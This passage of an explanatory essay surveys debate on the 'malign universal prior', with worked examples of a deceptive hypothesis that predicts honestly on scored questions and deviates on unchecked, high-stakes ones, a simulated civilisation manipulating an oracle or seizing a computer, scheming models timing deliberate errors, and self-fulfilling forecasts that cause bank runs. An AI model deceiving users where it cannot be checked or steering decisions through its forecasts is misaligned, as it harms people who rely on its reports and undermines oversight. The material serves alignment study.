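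Speed is one reason to doubt that the simulated civilisation would have any influence. People who build a predictor for practical use would favour fast programs, and a program that computes the history of a universe before it prints anything useful is extremely slow. The inhabitants would also have to simulate a predictor that was simulating them. Each level of nesting adds work, because they must also simulate irrelevant galaxies and other programs, so their simulation of themselves would always lag behind. By the time they found the moment when the predictor read their output, that moment would be in their distant past.

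One commenter replied that people often influence a process they couldn't reproduce. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. A chess program has to account for an opponent who is anticipating its replies, but it can play well even if it treats the moves furthest ahead as random. The commenter agreed that a malign hypothesis must predict more efficiently than the predictor that contains it, but thought this was possible for most real predictors. In reply, nostalgebraist pointed out that a tiny correction can completely change the behaviour of some physical systems. A thin layer of air around a wing, for example, strongly affects the forces on it. Approximating an uncomputable prior might also be sensitive to small corrections, but nobody in the discussion had a model that could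 settle this.

Christiano had written about this efficiency gap earlier, in a comment under Xu's post. He argued that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is wasting computing power that could have made the predictor smarter. Designers have other reasons to avoid building a predictor so much weaker than the agents in its prior, so he thinks the malign prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. Deleting the malign hypotheses would not solve the problem, because it would make the predictor even weaker. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, disagreed that the predictor would have to waste computing power this way. She argued that a capable predictor can reason about what a simulated civilisation would do without running it.

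If Kosoy is right, a penalty on running time offers less protection than nostalgebraist's argument suggests. Xu thinks a "speed prior", which gives slow programs less weight, might help somewhat. But Xu also reports Hubinger's objection that a fast program can save time by running a component that was not itself selected for speed, and that this component could use the time it wastes for planning.

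### Would they bother?

A civilisation with this much computing power might prefer to use it in its own universe. Xu grants that simulating other universes would take a lot of computing power, but replies that the amount is roughly fixed while the number of universes to influence is very large. Civilisations with opposite aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that one simple universe could outweigh all the others on any given decision, because weights fall exponentially with program length. Alternatively, a hundred equal rivals could agree that each would act with a probability of 1 per cent. Each could then expect a hundredth of the gains, which might still be worth having.

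Another possibility is that nobody uses the universal prior for important decisions because everybody has worked out that it is malign. A simulated civilisation would then have no decisions to influence, and so no reason to try. As Xu notes, this reasoning fails if the inhabitants of some universe have enough computing power to approximate the prior and start relying on it before any of them has thought of the argument that it is malign. A user could also make the programming language depend on precise historical details, so that a civilisation couldn't predict which version of the prior to target without using a lot of computation to simulate that history.

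### Adversaria and Predictoria

Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument because he thought that Solomonoff induction reasons correctly. If it concludes that it is probably in a simulation, perhaps people should believe the same about themselves, in which case the conclusion is not the result of an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* explains why he now gives the argument some credence. Solomonoff induction ignores the fact that anything predicting our universe must be part of it. It would therefore consider it unlikely that its data would come from a robot's sensors rather than the inside of a star, and a simulation would explain why they do. Wyeth compares this to arguing for God from the unlikelihood of being a thinking creature instead of a rock.

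He gives the name Predictoria to the universe where someone uses the prior. Adversaria is a simple universe whose inhabitants run simulations of Predictoria and interfere with them just after important decisions. If the predictor forecasts such interference, its predictions depend on what Adversaria's inhabitants want.

Wyeth quotes a bit count by Wei Dai, who assumes that both worlds have the same laws of physics:

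real Predictoria: K(P) + K(IC_P | P) + K(Ptr_P | …)

simulated Predictoria: K(P) + K(IC_A | P) + K(Ptr_Sim | …)

P stands for the laws, IC_P and IC_A for the starting conditions of the two worlds, and Ptr for a pointer to the real planet or to one simulation of it. K(a) is the length in bits of the shortest description of a, and K(a | b) is that length given b. The second line doesn't include a description of the simulators or their machines, because both develop from the starting conditions. If the two totals are about equal and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the copies together outweigh the original by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits. But the weights of all possible pointers add up to at most 1, so, with everything else equal, the copies' lead in bits can't exceed the length of the pointer to the real planet.

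Adversaria's influence should also decline over time, because a full description of the simulation has to include the moment of interference. Fewer than 2^20 moments have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, which is less than one in a million of the first 2^40 seconds (about 35,000 years). Moments with short descriptions therefore become rarer, and the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere. Wyeth considers this argument sound but not a full answer, since the possibility of interference could still affect the forecasts for many years, especially around important moments. Dai suggests that the simulators could stop each copy after interfering with it and start again from an undisturbed one, so that their share of the weight would not decline.

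Wyeth then lists the argument's requirements. Adversaria has to be simple, and life has to evolve there fairly quickly, because pointing to a very late time may take too many bits. Its inhabitants need a great deal of computing power. They must also care strongly about universes they can affect only acausally, and Wyeth suspects that caring about them is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other civilisations with the same plan, although none of them can compute the prior they all want to influence. Predictoria has to be computable, and preferably simple. Its predictor must still be able to reason about Adversaria, which is presumably hard for anything in a computable world.

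Even if all of this holds, Wyeth does not expect Adversaria to beat the alternatives by much, though the gap in the invented table is 350 bits. He is unsure whether Adversaria's laws take more or fewer bits than a pointer to a planet with a predictor on it, because a world full of intelligent life also makes it easier to describe where intelligence is found elsewhere. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, has nothing newer than this post. Demski last edited the list in February 2026.

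In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that a predictor with a good decision theory could refuse to give in to the simulators, who would then have no reason to simulate it. Another reader objected that malign hypotheses don't look like threats to an agent that holds them. The agent just believes that most of its options will turn out badly, and it can't choose sensibly while ignoring its own beliefs.

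### The same argument without Solomonoff

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without Turing machines. In the thought experiment, humanity has built an honest, superintelligent oracle and is in a territorial dispute with an alien civilisation. It asks the oracle whether the president, looking back in ten years, will approve of having gone to war or of having given in. By any ordinary calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulations of an oracle at such a moment take few resources to run, and that there may be millions of them for every real case. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that the likeliest simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. Those simulators would show a disappointed president if the oracle recommended war and a satisfied one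 if it recommended surrender. The oracle therefore honestly predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

The original argument fits this pattern. The simulations in Matolcsi's story outweigh reality because there are so many of them, but in Solomonoff induction a single simulation can outweigh reality if both its universe and its place within that universe have short descriptions.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is to ask for probabilities when the decision depends on expected values. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for every real one, but the real decision affects a trillion times as much as each simulated one. The oracle is then 99.9999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, yet the real case accounts for 99.9999 per cent of what is at stake. Someone who cares about the total consequences should act as if the situation were real. This is a good reason not to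 base the decision on the oracle's forecast, but it doesn't correct the forecast.

The story avoids Cohen's objection about output tapes because the oracle never needs to read a message. It also avoids some of nostalgebraist's objections, because the simulators can be copying an ordinary computable oracle. But it relies on the oracle being able to guess what distant simulators want. The manipulation also differs in that the oracle reports its best estimate throughout and nothing inside it deviates. Matolcsi thinks that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

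### Removing the pointer to the sensor

Kosoy also thinks that the details of Solomonoff induction matter little. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy imagines a very intelligent being that wakes without memories among wizards who have summoned it to save their world. The being soon understands that world's laws, but they don't explain why it is the summoned being rather than someone else. A simulation would explain this if the simulators cared only about the summoned being's point of view. Kosoy concludes that three things make an AI vulnerable: a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to work out what simulators would do, and hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations.

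A hypothesis of that last kind needs what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which connect the laws of physics to the data. In the table, they are the 500 bits that the camera program uses for finding the camera and decoding its state. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose a kind of agent that doesn't need them. Its hypotheses describe a physical universe together with facts about computations, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which computations that universe runs. The agent can then locate itself wherever the universe runs its program, without a separate pointer to a sensor. ("Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, gives the example of leaving the odds open for every odd-numbered bit.)

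Without bridge rules, the camera program in the table shrinks from 800 bits to 300, and the civilisation program from 450 to 350. The camera program is then 50 bits shorter. Kosoy says that physicalism removes the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses but not the hypotheses themselves, so that other safeguards could deal with them. For example, a system might act only if every hypothesis above some minimum weight agrees.

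Christiano doubted that this would be enough. He argued that such thresholds stop working if malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight, so the honest hypothesis must be within about 30 bits of the malign ones. He thought the malign hypotheses would keep too large an advantage, because their inhabitants could still concentrate on influential decisions. The result in the table is also fragile, since the civilisation program would again lead by 50 bits if the civilisation's universe took 200 bits to describe instead of 300. In Christiano's view, ruling out malign hypotheses requires an agent that chooses actions by their expected consequences and uses Solomonoff induction only to work out those consequences.

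Kosoy replied that once the bridge rules are gone, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about them that the true one couldn't. Kosoy gave one possible example, the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism and which physicists can measure but can't derive. If its value turned out to be exactly what simulators would prefer, an AI would have real evidence of a simulation, and Kosoy suggested that the AI could then rationally reason about the simulators.

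## A question whose answer is never checked

H could overtake M after one deviation only because the learner observed the outcome and updated the weights. For some important questions, the learner never observes the outcome. Suppose a government trains a predictor on a million questions with known answers, then asks it ten questions about a planned nuclear waste store, each about what will happen underground over the next 10,000 years. The government will use the forecasts to decide where to build, and nobody alive today will be able to score them.

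### Ten deviations for free

H and M again start with equal weights. After the million scored questions, the crude hypothesis C has practically no weight left, and H and M have half each because they have always agreed. On each of the ten remaining questions, the more likely outcome has a probability of 0.8. H assigns it 0.8 and M assigns it 0.01, so the mixture's forecast is about 0.41. The government therefore plans for the less likely outcome all ten times.

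When the learner sees an outcome x, it multiplies the ratio M/H by m(x)/h(x). When it sees nothing, Bayes' rule replaces m(x) and h(x) with each hypothesis's total probability over all possible outcomes. Both totals are 1 whatever the forecasts were, so the ratio stays the same, and M still has half the weight after the tenth question. If someone had scored the ten forecasts, M would have lost about 46 bits relative to H on average.

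M's good record doesn't limit what it can predict about the waste store. A hypothesis assigns joint probabilities to the answers to all the questions, and M can combine the true probabilities for everything the learner will score with any probabilities for the rest. A geologist might find the result implausible, but that doesn't affect M's weight, which depends only on the prior and the answers the learner has seen.

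M has to recognise the ten decisive questions. Suppose it can tell only that they belong to a group of 1,000, and the learner scores the other 990. If M deviates on a question from this group, there is a 1 per cent chance that the question is decisive and a 99 per cent chance that it is scored, in which case M loses 4.6 bits on average and gains nothing. A user who can produce scored questions that look just like the decisive ones is therefore fairly safe. That would be difficult here, because a date 10,000 years ahead is easy to spot.

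### Answers that arrive too late

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a milder case. A person will think for a year in a sealed room and then produce an answer. The users ask the predictor what the answer will be, and when the year is over they give it the real answer. They use the forecast to avoid waiting, so they act on it long before they can check it.

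Suppose they ask ten such questions during the year, with the same probabilities as before. In the table, M deviates on all ten, and the more likely outcome happens for eight of them, including the first.

| When the learner sees the answers | M's weight at the second question | Mixture's second forecast (true probability 0.80) | M's weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each question | 0.012 | 0.79 | about 10^−14 |
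| After all ten questions | 0.5 | 0.41 | about 10^−14 |
| Never | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

If the answers arrive one at a time, M can deviate effectively only once, because it then has too little weight to move the second forecast much. If they all arrive at the end, M loses just as much weight, but only after it has influenced all ten decisions.

The delay also lets the mixture exceed its error budget. H has half the weight, which leaves a budget of one bit, so if each answer arrived before the next forecast, the mixture could lose at most one bit more than H over the ten questions. With the weights frozen, it loses an average of 0.47 bits more than H per question, or 4.7 bits in total. The limit doesn't apply here because its proof assumes that the weights behind each forecast already reflect all the earlier answers.

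Even a prompt answer can come too late if the harm is irreversible. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the admittedly contrived example of someone who uses the prior to decide which program to write and run next. A simulated civilisation could propose a program that brings it into the user's universe. Feedback might show within a minute that the forecast was bad, and the learner would cut the hypothesis's weight as usual, but by then the civilisation would no longer need that weight and might even control the computer that does the updating.

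### What enough data can guarantee

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, suspected a flaw in the argument for a malign universal prior, because Solomonoff induction has performance guarantees. Xu's post mentions only a weak guarantee, that no method predicts better than the Solomonoff prior on average across all possible data sequences. A simulated civilisation therefore can't predict well in every universe. Xu answers that it doesn't need to, because it can accept bad predictions in universes it doesn't want to influence.

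In a review of the post, Wentworth pointed out that the real guarantee is stronger, because Solomonoff induction, given enough data, predicts as well as the best program in every computable world. The civilisation gains nothing by specialising, since the mixture also contains the true program for any computable world it targets. If the civilisation kept deviating from that program's predictions, it would eventually lose all its influence to that program. Wentworth concluded that users could avoid the problem by giving the predictor enough data before asking it anything, although nobody can work out how much is enough, because the bound contains an uncomputable constant.

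The conclusion is stronger than the guarantee supports. The guarantee rules out an endless series of scored deviations, but it does not reduce the weight of a malign program that has always been honest, as with M and H.

According to Wentworth, the arguments for malign agents seem convincing despite the guarantee because they involve worlds to which it doesn't apply. Solomonoff induction isn't computable, so the guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains a second Solomonoff inductor or reacts to the predictor's output. For example, someone could run a copy of the predictor, see which bit it gives the higher probability and make the other one happen. The predictor would then lose at least one bit in every round, and a program that always assigned 50 per cent to each outcome would do at least as well. Wentworth's other examples are AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction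 to pursue reward and whose actions affect its later data, and Demski's Predict-O-Matic, whose forecasts can be self-fulfilling.

The trick with the copy also works against predictors that a computer can run. We would like a universal predictor to be computable and to succeed on every computable sequence. It can't do both, because a short program could run the predictor and always print the bit to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. Sterkenburg (2026) discusses this conflict, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in criticising Rudolf Carnap's theory of induction.

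Wentworth therefore regards Solomonoff induction as malign only in particular environments. The hypotheses have to include malign agents, and the environment has to contain something like a feedback loop or other agents. He also argues that researchers already knew Solomonoff induction works badly in worlds that contain the predictor, and that they need to solve this problem for other reasons. Once they do, he expects malign agents to stop being a problem without any separate work.

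### Knowing which answer is right

Christiano replied that the argument for malign behaviour assumes only that users get no feedback on some important decisions and that malign agents in the prior can recognise those decisions. The agents can then deviate only on those. He agreed that the malign prior wouldn't matter if users got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from any catastrophe. But he didn't see how a better treatment of worlds that contain the predictor would help. He thought the same problem would arise if one replaced Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it.

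The waste store example supports Christiano's view. The movement of groundwater under a site over 10,000 years could follow a computable process that contains no predictor and is unaffected by forecasts. The guarantee still holds there, but it covers only data that the predictor eventually receives. M gains by deviating only if the government reacts to the forecasts, but that reaction doesn't have to change any of the answers.

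Wentworth said that the idea of feedback got closer to the central issue than his own explanation had, but he understood feedback more broadly, as the ability to tell which decision is right. If users can do that for every class of decisions that a malign agent could recognise, they can put examples from each class into the training data and remove the agent's influence before they rely on the predictor. Wentworth therefore considered catastrophes less central than Christiano did. Someone replied that users also have to find the relevant examples. They could search for them in advance, as developers do in adversarial training when they look for inputs that make a system fail. If no single error would be catastrophic, they could also wait for the examples to come up in use. But if an error could be catastrophic and users can't find the dangerous inputs beforehand, they could die the first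 time one comes up, even if they would have known the right answer.

By Wentworth's standard, the sealed room is a much smaller problem than the waste store. The users could train the predictor on what people in sealed rooms concluded in earlier years, whereas nobody has a record of the next 10,000 years. However, training on past conclusions removes M only if M deviates during training. If M can easily tell the old questions from the new ones, it can answer the old ones honestly and lose nothing.

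### Errors that fit inside the bound

In 2025, two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* debated whether limits on total error rule out malign agents. One, who defended such limits, preferred to consider a version of Solomonoff induction that a computer could run. It gives equal starting weights to all programs of some fixed length N and stops each one after a fixed number of steps. A predictor that needs only K bits appears among these programs about 2^(N−K) times, once for each way of filling the unused bits, so its copies together have a weight of about 2^−K. The total loss of this version therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most about K bits, as in the original Solomonoff induction.

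The critic objected that a time limit would probably exclude the true laws of our universe, which take an enormous amount of computation to run. The surviving programs would be whichever ones happened to predict well, perhaps including another learning algorithm with its own prior. The defender accepted this, wanting only a computable predictor that worked. The critic then asked how anyone would know that the winning program generalised well, had no goals of its own and didn't make predictions in order to change the world. The defender answered that the error bounds showed it.

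The critic thought that the bounds held only on average or in the long run, and considered paying $400 for a post explaining how such bounds could rule out inner optimisers. The defender pointed out that the bound covers the predictor's total expected error over all the data. The critic already knew that bound, and answered that an inner optimiser can stay well within it and choose when to make its deliberate mistakes, as M did in the three-hypothesis example.

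*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives limits of this sort for a learner that predicts the labels of its inputs. The standard bound for Solomonoff induction still holds here, and a computable version with limited resources satisfies a somewhat weaker one. A bound on total error doesn't require later questions to resemble earlier ones, so it would cover ten questions about nuclear waste after a million about the weather, but only if their labels arrived. Even then, M could make whatever errors the bound still allowed on those ten questions.

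The critic also mentioned false predictions about options that the user is unlikely to choose. These can go unscored even if the user checks every forecast she can. Suppose she is choosing between plan A, which would succeed with probability 0.9, and plan B, which would succeed with probability 0.6. H reports both correctly. M also gives B 0.6 but gives A only 0.1. With equal weights, the mixture puts A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, so the user picks B. She sees only how B turns out, so M's false forecast for A is never scored, and M loses no weight because its forecast for B was accurate.

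M can't exaggerate the merits of a bad plan without losing weight, because the user would try the plan and score the forecast. But it can understate how well every better plan would work and forecast accurately for the one it prefers. The user can penalize this by occasionally trying a plan at random. If she tries A one time in a hundred, M loses 0.025 bits per choice on average, so it takes about forty choices to halve M's weight relative to H. That may be too slow if the choices are important, and some plans are too dangerous to try at random.

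Ryan Greenblatt and Jeremy Gillen, who both work on AI safety, discuss average performance in an exchange in *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*. Greenblatt suggests that a scheming model could behave arbitrarily badly in a few actions or over a short period, even if continued training made it perform well on average by its developers' metrics. Gillen replies that good average performance means very little if the model can still plausibly get away with mistakes, deliberate or otherwise.

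### An inner or an outer problem?

Researchers disagree about whether the malign prior is an outer problem, which lies in the training objective, or an inner one, which lies in the learned model's own goal. Lukas Finnveden argues in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that it is an inner problem. Hubinger had defined a loss function as outer aligned at optimum if all the models that perform optimally on it are aligned with our goals. He had counted some systems that rely on prediction as misaligned because the universal prior is probably malign. Finnveden points out that optimal performance here means the lowest possible loss on every data point the model ever encounters, during or after training, so a model that ever sacrifices accuracy to pursue another goal is not optimal. Users can't tell whether a model is optimal in this sense, because a malign model can do well on both the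 training data and held-out test data, and sacrifice accuracy only once it is in use.

This argument works only if every question has a right answer, even if nobody sees it. For the waste store, what happens to the rock beneath it will determine the answer. Finnveden notes that the right answer is harder to define for a language model trained on existing text, because someone has to specify which texts would have come next in situations that never occurred. One could define them as whatever a universal prior predicts after seeing the training text, but then the standard of correctness would itself be malign.

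Wentworth reached nearly the opposite view in a comment on Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He imagines a user who asks a model what Dr Nefarious will do. Dr Nefarious lives in the same world as the user and wants to manipulate other people's models of it. A forecast that doesn't depend on his decision is useless, but if it does depend on his decision, he can choose his behaviour so that the forecast leads the user to act as he wishes. The user could avoid the problem by not asking, but may need to know. Wentworth says that we don't even know what we would want the model to do, which is an outer question, even though the case looks like an inner failure because the model contains a hostile agent.

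In his second example, an agent inside the predictor makes a deal with an unrelated agent in the outside world, each by simulating the other. The outside agent produces a string of bits that the inner agent predicts perfectly, which increases the inner agent's weight. In return, the inner agent manipulates the user on the outside agent's behalf. If the string is 40 bits long and H gives each bit even odds, the inner agent's weight grows by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion, relative to H's. That would offset the loss from eight deviations of 4.6 bits each. In the three-hypothesis example, M could never expect to gain on H because H used the true probabilities. The inner agent can gain on H here because the outside agent has arranged for only the inner agent to know what comes next.

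Wentworth claims that, in general, malign agents succeed in such cases only because the objective and the prior don't handle some structure in the environment as we would like. He counts the data and the prior as part of the outer problem because an objective has no definite meaning without them. Swapping "true" and "false" in an image classifier's objective would clearly make it a bad objective, and swapping the labels in the data has exactly the same effect. If the objective, data and prior were all correct, the best possible model would be safe, and the only inner problem left would be that a malign agent might exploit an imperfect search for that model. By this reasoning, the waste store is presumably an outer problem too, since the predictor can't learn from the training data what the government wants from it on those ten questions.

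Another participant suggested a third category, defence against adversaries. If a hostile AI breaks into a system and changes its goals, we wouldn't normally call that an alignment failure, and perhaps the same applies if the system is harmed by modelling a hostile AI.

Demski replied that a problem can be both inner and outer, since the two definitions don't exclude each other. Wentworth accepted this in principle but thought such problems should still count as outer, because people have to solve the outer part anyway, and solving it would leave only the search problem. Demski answered that getting the prior right may well be part of saying what we want, but a bad prior is also exactly what Christiano and Hubinger had been worried about. Everyone in the discussion agreed that somebody has to fix it, so the label matters less than the kind of theory the problem requires.

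Demski's argument seems stronger on that point. Statisticians usually judge a prior by whether its average error is low and its mistakes become rare. Demski calls these the mundane issues and thinks existing tools can deal with them. Malign agents raise what he calls extraordinary issues, which concern one-time events and seem to need new concepts. We may have good reason to think a prior is nearly optimal for prediction but no reason to rely on it for decisions, because a rare error can be catastrophic if an adversary chooses where it occurs.

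The prospectus suggests that a formal theory could weight errors by their importance. If M deviates on ten questions out of 1,000,010, its error rate is 0.001 per cent. If each of those ten decisive questions counts as much as a million ordinary ones, its weighted error rate is 91 per cent. This measure would describe the damage correctly, but a learner could train on it only with answers to some of the decisive questions. Demski also proposes research on planning methods that don't rely entirely on their own prior, which might help even if those answers are never available.

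## A forecast that can cause a bank failure

Demski's 2019 parable about the Predict-O-Matic deals with events that forecasts can influence, unlike what happens under a nuclear waste store. In the story, an intern argues that several forecasts of the same event might each come true if the machine announced it, so the machine would have to choose between them somehow. Other characters have other theories, and none of them turns out to be quite right.

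Suppose the event is the failure of a bank whose depositors read the forecast. If the announced risk is below 0.3, they leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.02. If the announced risk is 0.3 or higher, so many of them withdraw their savings that the bank fails with probability 0.99. A forecaster who announces 0.02 is therefore right, and so is one who announces 0.99. Announcing 0.5 would be wrong, because the bank would then fail with probability 0.99.

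The response function f(p) gives the true probability of the event after someone announces a forecast of p. An accurate announcement is a fixed point of this function, where p = f(p). The forecast of 0.99 is also a self-fulfilling prediction, because it is accurate only if someone announces it. If nobody published a forecast, the depositors would stay calm and the risk would be 0.02.

The expected log loss of the two accurate forecasts, in nats, is

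announcing 0.02: −0.02 ln 0.02 − 0.98 ln 0.98 = 0.098

announcing 0.99: −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056

A predictor that compared these numbers would therefore score better by causing the run. The alarming forecast has the lower expected loss only because a probability of 0.99 is closer to certainty than one of 0.02. The score doesn't include the savings that people lose in a run. If the risk to a calm bank were 0.005, the calm forecast would have an expected loss of 0.031 and would be the better choice.

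### How much weight it takes to start a run

Now put M into a mixture. M reports 0.99 and all the other hypotheses report 0.02. If M has weight w, the mixture announces 0.02 + 0.97w. This reaches 0.3 when

w = (0.3 − 0.02) / (0.99 − 0.02) = 0.289

| M's weight before | Announced risk | True risk | What usually happens | M's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.02 | the bank survives | 0.003 |
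| 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.02 | the bank survives | 0.004 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.99 | the bank fails | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.99 | the bank fails | 0.97 |

With a weight of 0.2, M is in the same position as in the three-hypothesis example. Its forecast is false, the bank survives, and M's weight relative to the others falls by a factor of 98. With a weight of 0.4, the same forecast causes the run it predicts, and M's relative weight grows by a factor of 49.5.

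The earlier proof that M can't expect to gain on an honest rival assumed that events occur with the probabilities the rival reports. This assumption still holds when M's weight is 0.2. When M's weight is 0.4, the others report 0.02 for an event whose true probability is 0.99, and the expected ratio of M's weight to theirs grows 49-fold in one round.

The error budget doesn't show a problem either. When the bank fails, the mixture loses 0.9 nats and the hypotheses that assigned failure a probability of 0.02 lose 3.9 each, so by this measure the mixture has done well. The guarantee compares the mixture with its members on the events that happened, but doesn't compare those events with the ones that would have followed a different announcement.

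M's advantage also carries over to the next bank. With a weight of 0.97, M raises the next announcement to 0.96, which starts another run, and the hypotheses that predict calm lose still more weight. After two failures, the mixture forecasts almost perfectly.

M can reach a weight of 0.29 by forecasting 0.02 along with everybody else until the hypotheses that predict badly have lost most of their weight. Its weight relative to equally accurate rivals stays the same throughout, so it must start with at least 0.41 times their combined weight. If there are two such rivals and each started with the same weight as M, M ends up with a third of the total and can start a run. With three, M gets only a quarter, and the announced forecast of 0.26 is slightly too low to cause one. Two malign hypotheses with weights of 0.15 each could still start a run together, though neither could alone.

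The weight M needs also depends on the bank and its depositors. It is (t − r)/(m − r), where t is the announced probability at which depositors panic, r is the probability the other hypotheses report and m is the probability M reports. If this bank's ordinary risk were 0.2 instead of 0.02, M would need a weight of only 0.13. If instead depositors panicked at 0.1, M would need 0.08. M therefore needs much less weight when the bank is shaky or its depositors panic easily. Exaggeration hardly helps, since reporting 1 instead of 0.99 lowers the threshold only from 0.289 to 0.286.

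A hypothesis with no inner agent that simply overestimates the fragility of banks would gain just as much from a run if it happened to have enough weight to cause one. But it would probably lose that weight first, because it would report 0.99 even while its weight was small, and its weight would fall by a factor of 98 whenever a bank survived. An inner agent can wait to make such a forecast until it has enough weight to cause a run. In the discussion under John_Maxwell's post about the Predict-O-Matic, Kosoy made the general point that a malign hypothesis loses weight when it makes a treacherous prediction, unless the prediction is self-fulfilling, in which case the hypothesis becomes stronger.

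Kosoy also described a version without agents. A learner estimates how often each of two outcomes, A and B, happens, and announces one of them at random in proportion to its estimate. When it announces A, A happens 99 per cent of the time, and when it announces B, B always happens. A learner that assumes its announcements have no effect will end up predicting B every time, because A happens slightly less often than the learner announces it. The drift is extremely slow. With these numbers, A's share shrinks roughly as n^−0.01 after n rounds, so the number of rounds must grow by a factor of about 10^30 for the share to halve. If A followed only half of the announcements of A, the number of rounds would only have to grow by a factor of four.

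### An honest rival with two right answers

The hypotheses that reported 0.02 modeled the bank but not the effect of the announcement. Suppose instead that the honest rival H accounts for the response function and every hypothesis's weight. If M has a weight of 0.4, the announcement will exceed 0.3 whatever H reports, so H also reports 0.99. M then gains no weight relative to H, although both gain weight relative to the other hypotheses.

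Now suppose M and H each have a weight of 0.2, and the remaining 0.6 belongs to hypotheses that always report 0.02. If H reports 0.02, the mixture announces 0.21 and the bank is safe. If H reports 0.99, the mixture announces 0.41 and the bank collapses. H is honest and always reports its best estimate, but either report would turn out right, so its best estimate depends on which report it is going to make. If H chose the report with the lower expected log loss, it would choose 0.99 and add the weight M needed to cause the collapse.

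So H doesn't offer the protection it did in the earlier cases unless we also assume something about how it chooses between accurate forecasts. An H that always chose the fixed point closest to what would happen without an announcement would be safe in this example, but the updating rule doesn't favor that version of H over the other.

A rival that understands what is going on does limit another strategy, in which M makes a false forecast to make later events more predictable. Suppose M falsely warns about bank A today, which makes bank B's customers so nervous that B is certain to fail tomorrow. M's weight falls by a factor of 98 when A survives. M then predicts B's failure correctly, but any rival that has noticed the nervous customers does too, and it gains as much as M without having lost weight on the false warning. M can gain from a forecast that comes true at once, but it generally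 can't recover the weight it loses by making later events more predictable, unless it is the only one to predict them.

### Which events respond this way

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can prevent what it predicts (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence events and still be accurate, but they didn't show how to find such a forecast.

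Whether M can exploit an event depends on the shape of f. If f is constant, as it would be if a state guarantee kept all depositors calm, the announcement has no effect. There is then only one accurate forecast, it isn't self-fulfilling, and M loses weight on average whenever it deviates from that forecast.

If f is continuous, at least one accurate forecast exists. At p = 0 the true probability can't be lower than the announcement, and at p = 1 it can't be higher, so the graph of f must meet the line y = p at least once. If the slope of f stays between −c and c for some c below 1, they meet exactly once. Between any two accurate forecasts, f rises by as much as p does, so its average slope there is 1.

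Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a smooth version of the bank run with three accurate forecasts:

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If a newspaper keeps publishing the true risk it observed after its previous forecast, its forecasts will move away from 0.6, where the slope is 1.2, and settle at 0.1 or 0.9. A first forecast of 0.59 eventually leads to 0.1, and one of 0.61 leads to 0.9. Two newspapers whose first forecasts differ by two percentage points can therefore end up with very different risks of a bank failure, though both forecasts will be accurate by then.

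If f jumps, there may be no accurate forecast. For example, a regulator might rescue every bank with an announced risk of 0.3 or more. A rescued bank fails with probability 0.02, and any other bank with probability 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 is then much too high because it triggers a rescue, and a forecast of 0.02 is much too low because it prevents one.

Perdomo proves that even in this case a forecaster can match the average outcome if she may choose her forecast at random. The regulator can announce 0.299 with a probability of 0.48 and 0.3 otherwise. About 48 per cent of the banks then go without help and fail 60 per cent of the time, while the rest fail 2 per cent of the time. Overall, about 30 per cent of the banks fail, as she forecast. With enough data, a learner can find such a strategy without knowing f. The forecasts are still little use to a depositor, because the risk at any one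 bank is either 60 per cent or 2 per cent.

Perdomo acknowledges this weakness. A forecaster can pass every test of whether the outcomes agree with her forecasts and still have the largest possible error. Suppose people's reactions always make the event exactly as likely as she announces, so that f(p) = p. If she announces 0.5 every time, her forecasts are accurate on average, but her expected squared error is 0.25, and announcing 0 or 1 would have reduced it to zero. Perdomo therefore suggests rethinking what predictors are for, since a forecaster who influences events is partly choosing them. That may be the right lesson for a health service that wants its forecasts to prevent disease, but it is less comforting if M is the one choosing.

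### When the best-scoring forecast is false

The forecasts of 0.02 and 0.99 were at least true once announced. A predictor that minimises its expected loss needn't be even that honest. Take a smooth response with a single accurate forecast:

f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5)

The accurate forecast is 0.5, with an expected log loss of 0.69 nats. If the predictor announces 0.96 instead, the true probability rises to 0.87 and the expected loss falls to 0.46. Overstating 0.87 as 0.96 adds 0.07 nats, but making the event more predictable reduces the loss by 0.30. By symmetry, announcing 0.04 lowers the true probability to 0.13 and gives the same expected loss. The predictor's score therefore gives it no reason to choose the lower forecast, even though the bank's depositors would strongly prefer the lower probability of failure.

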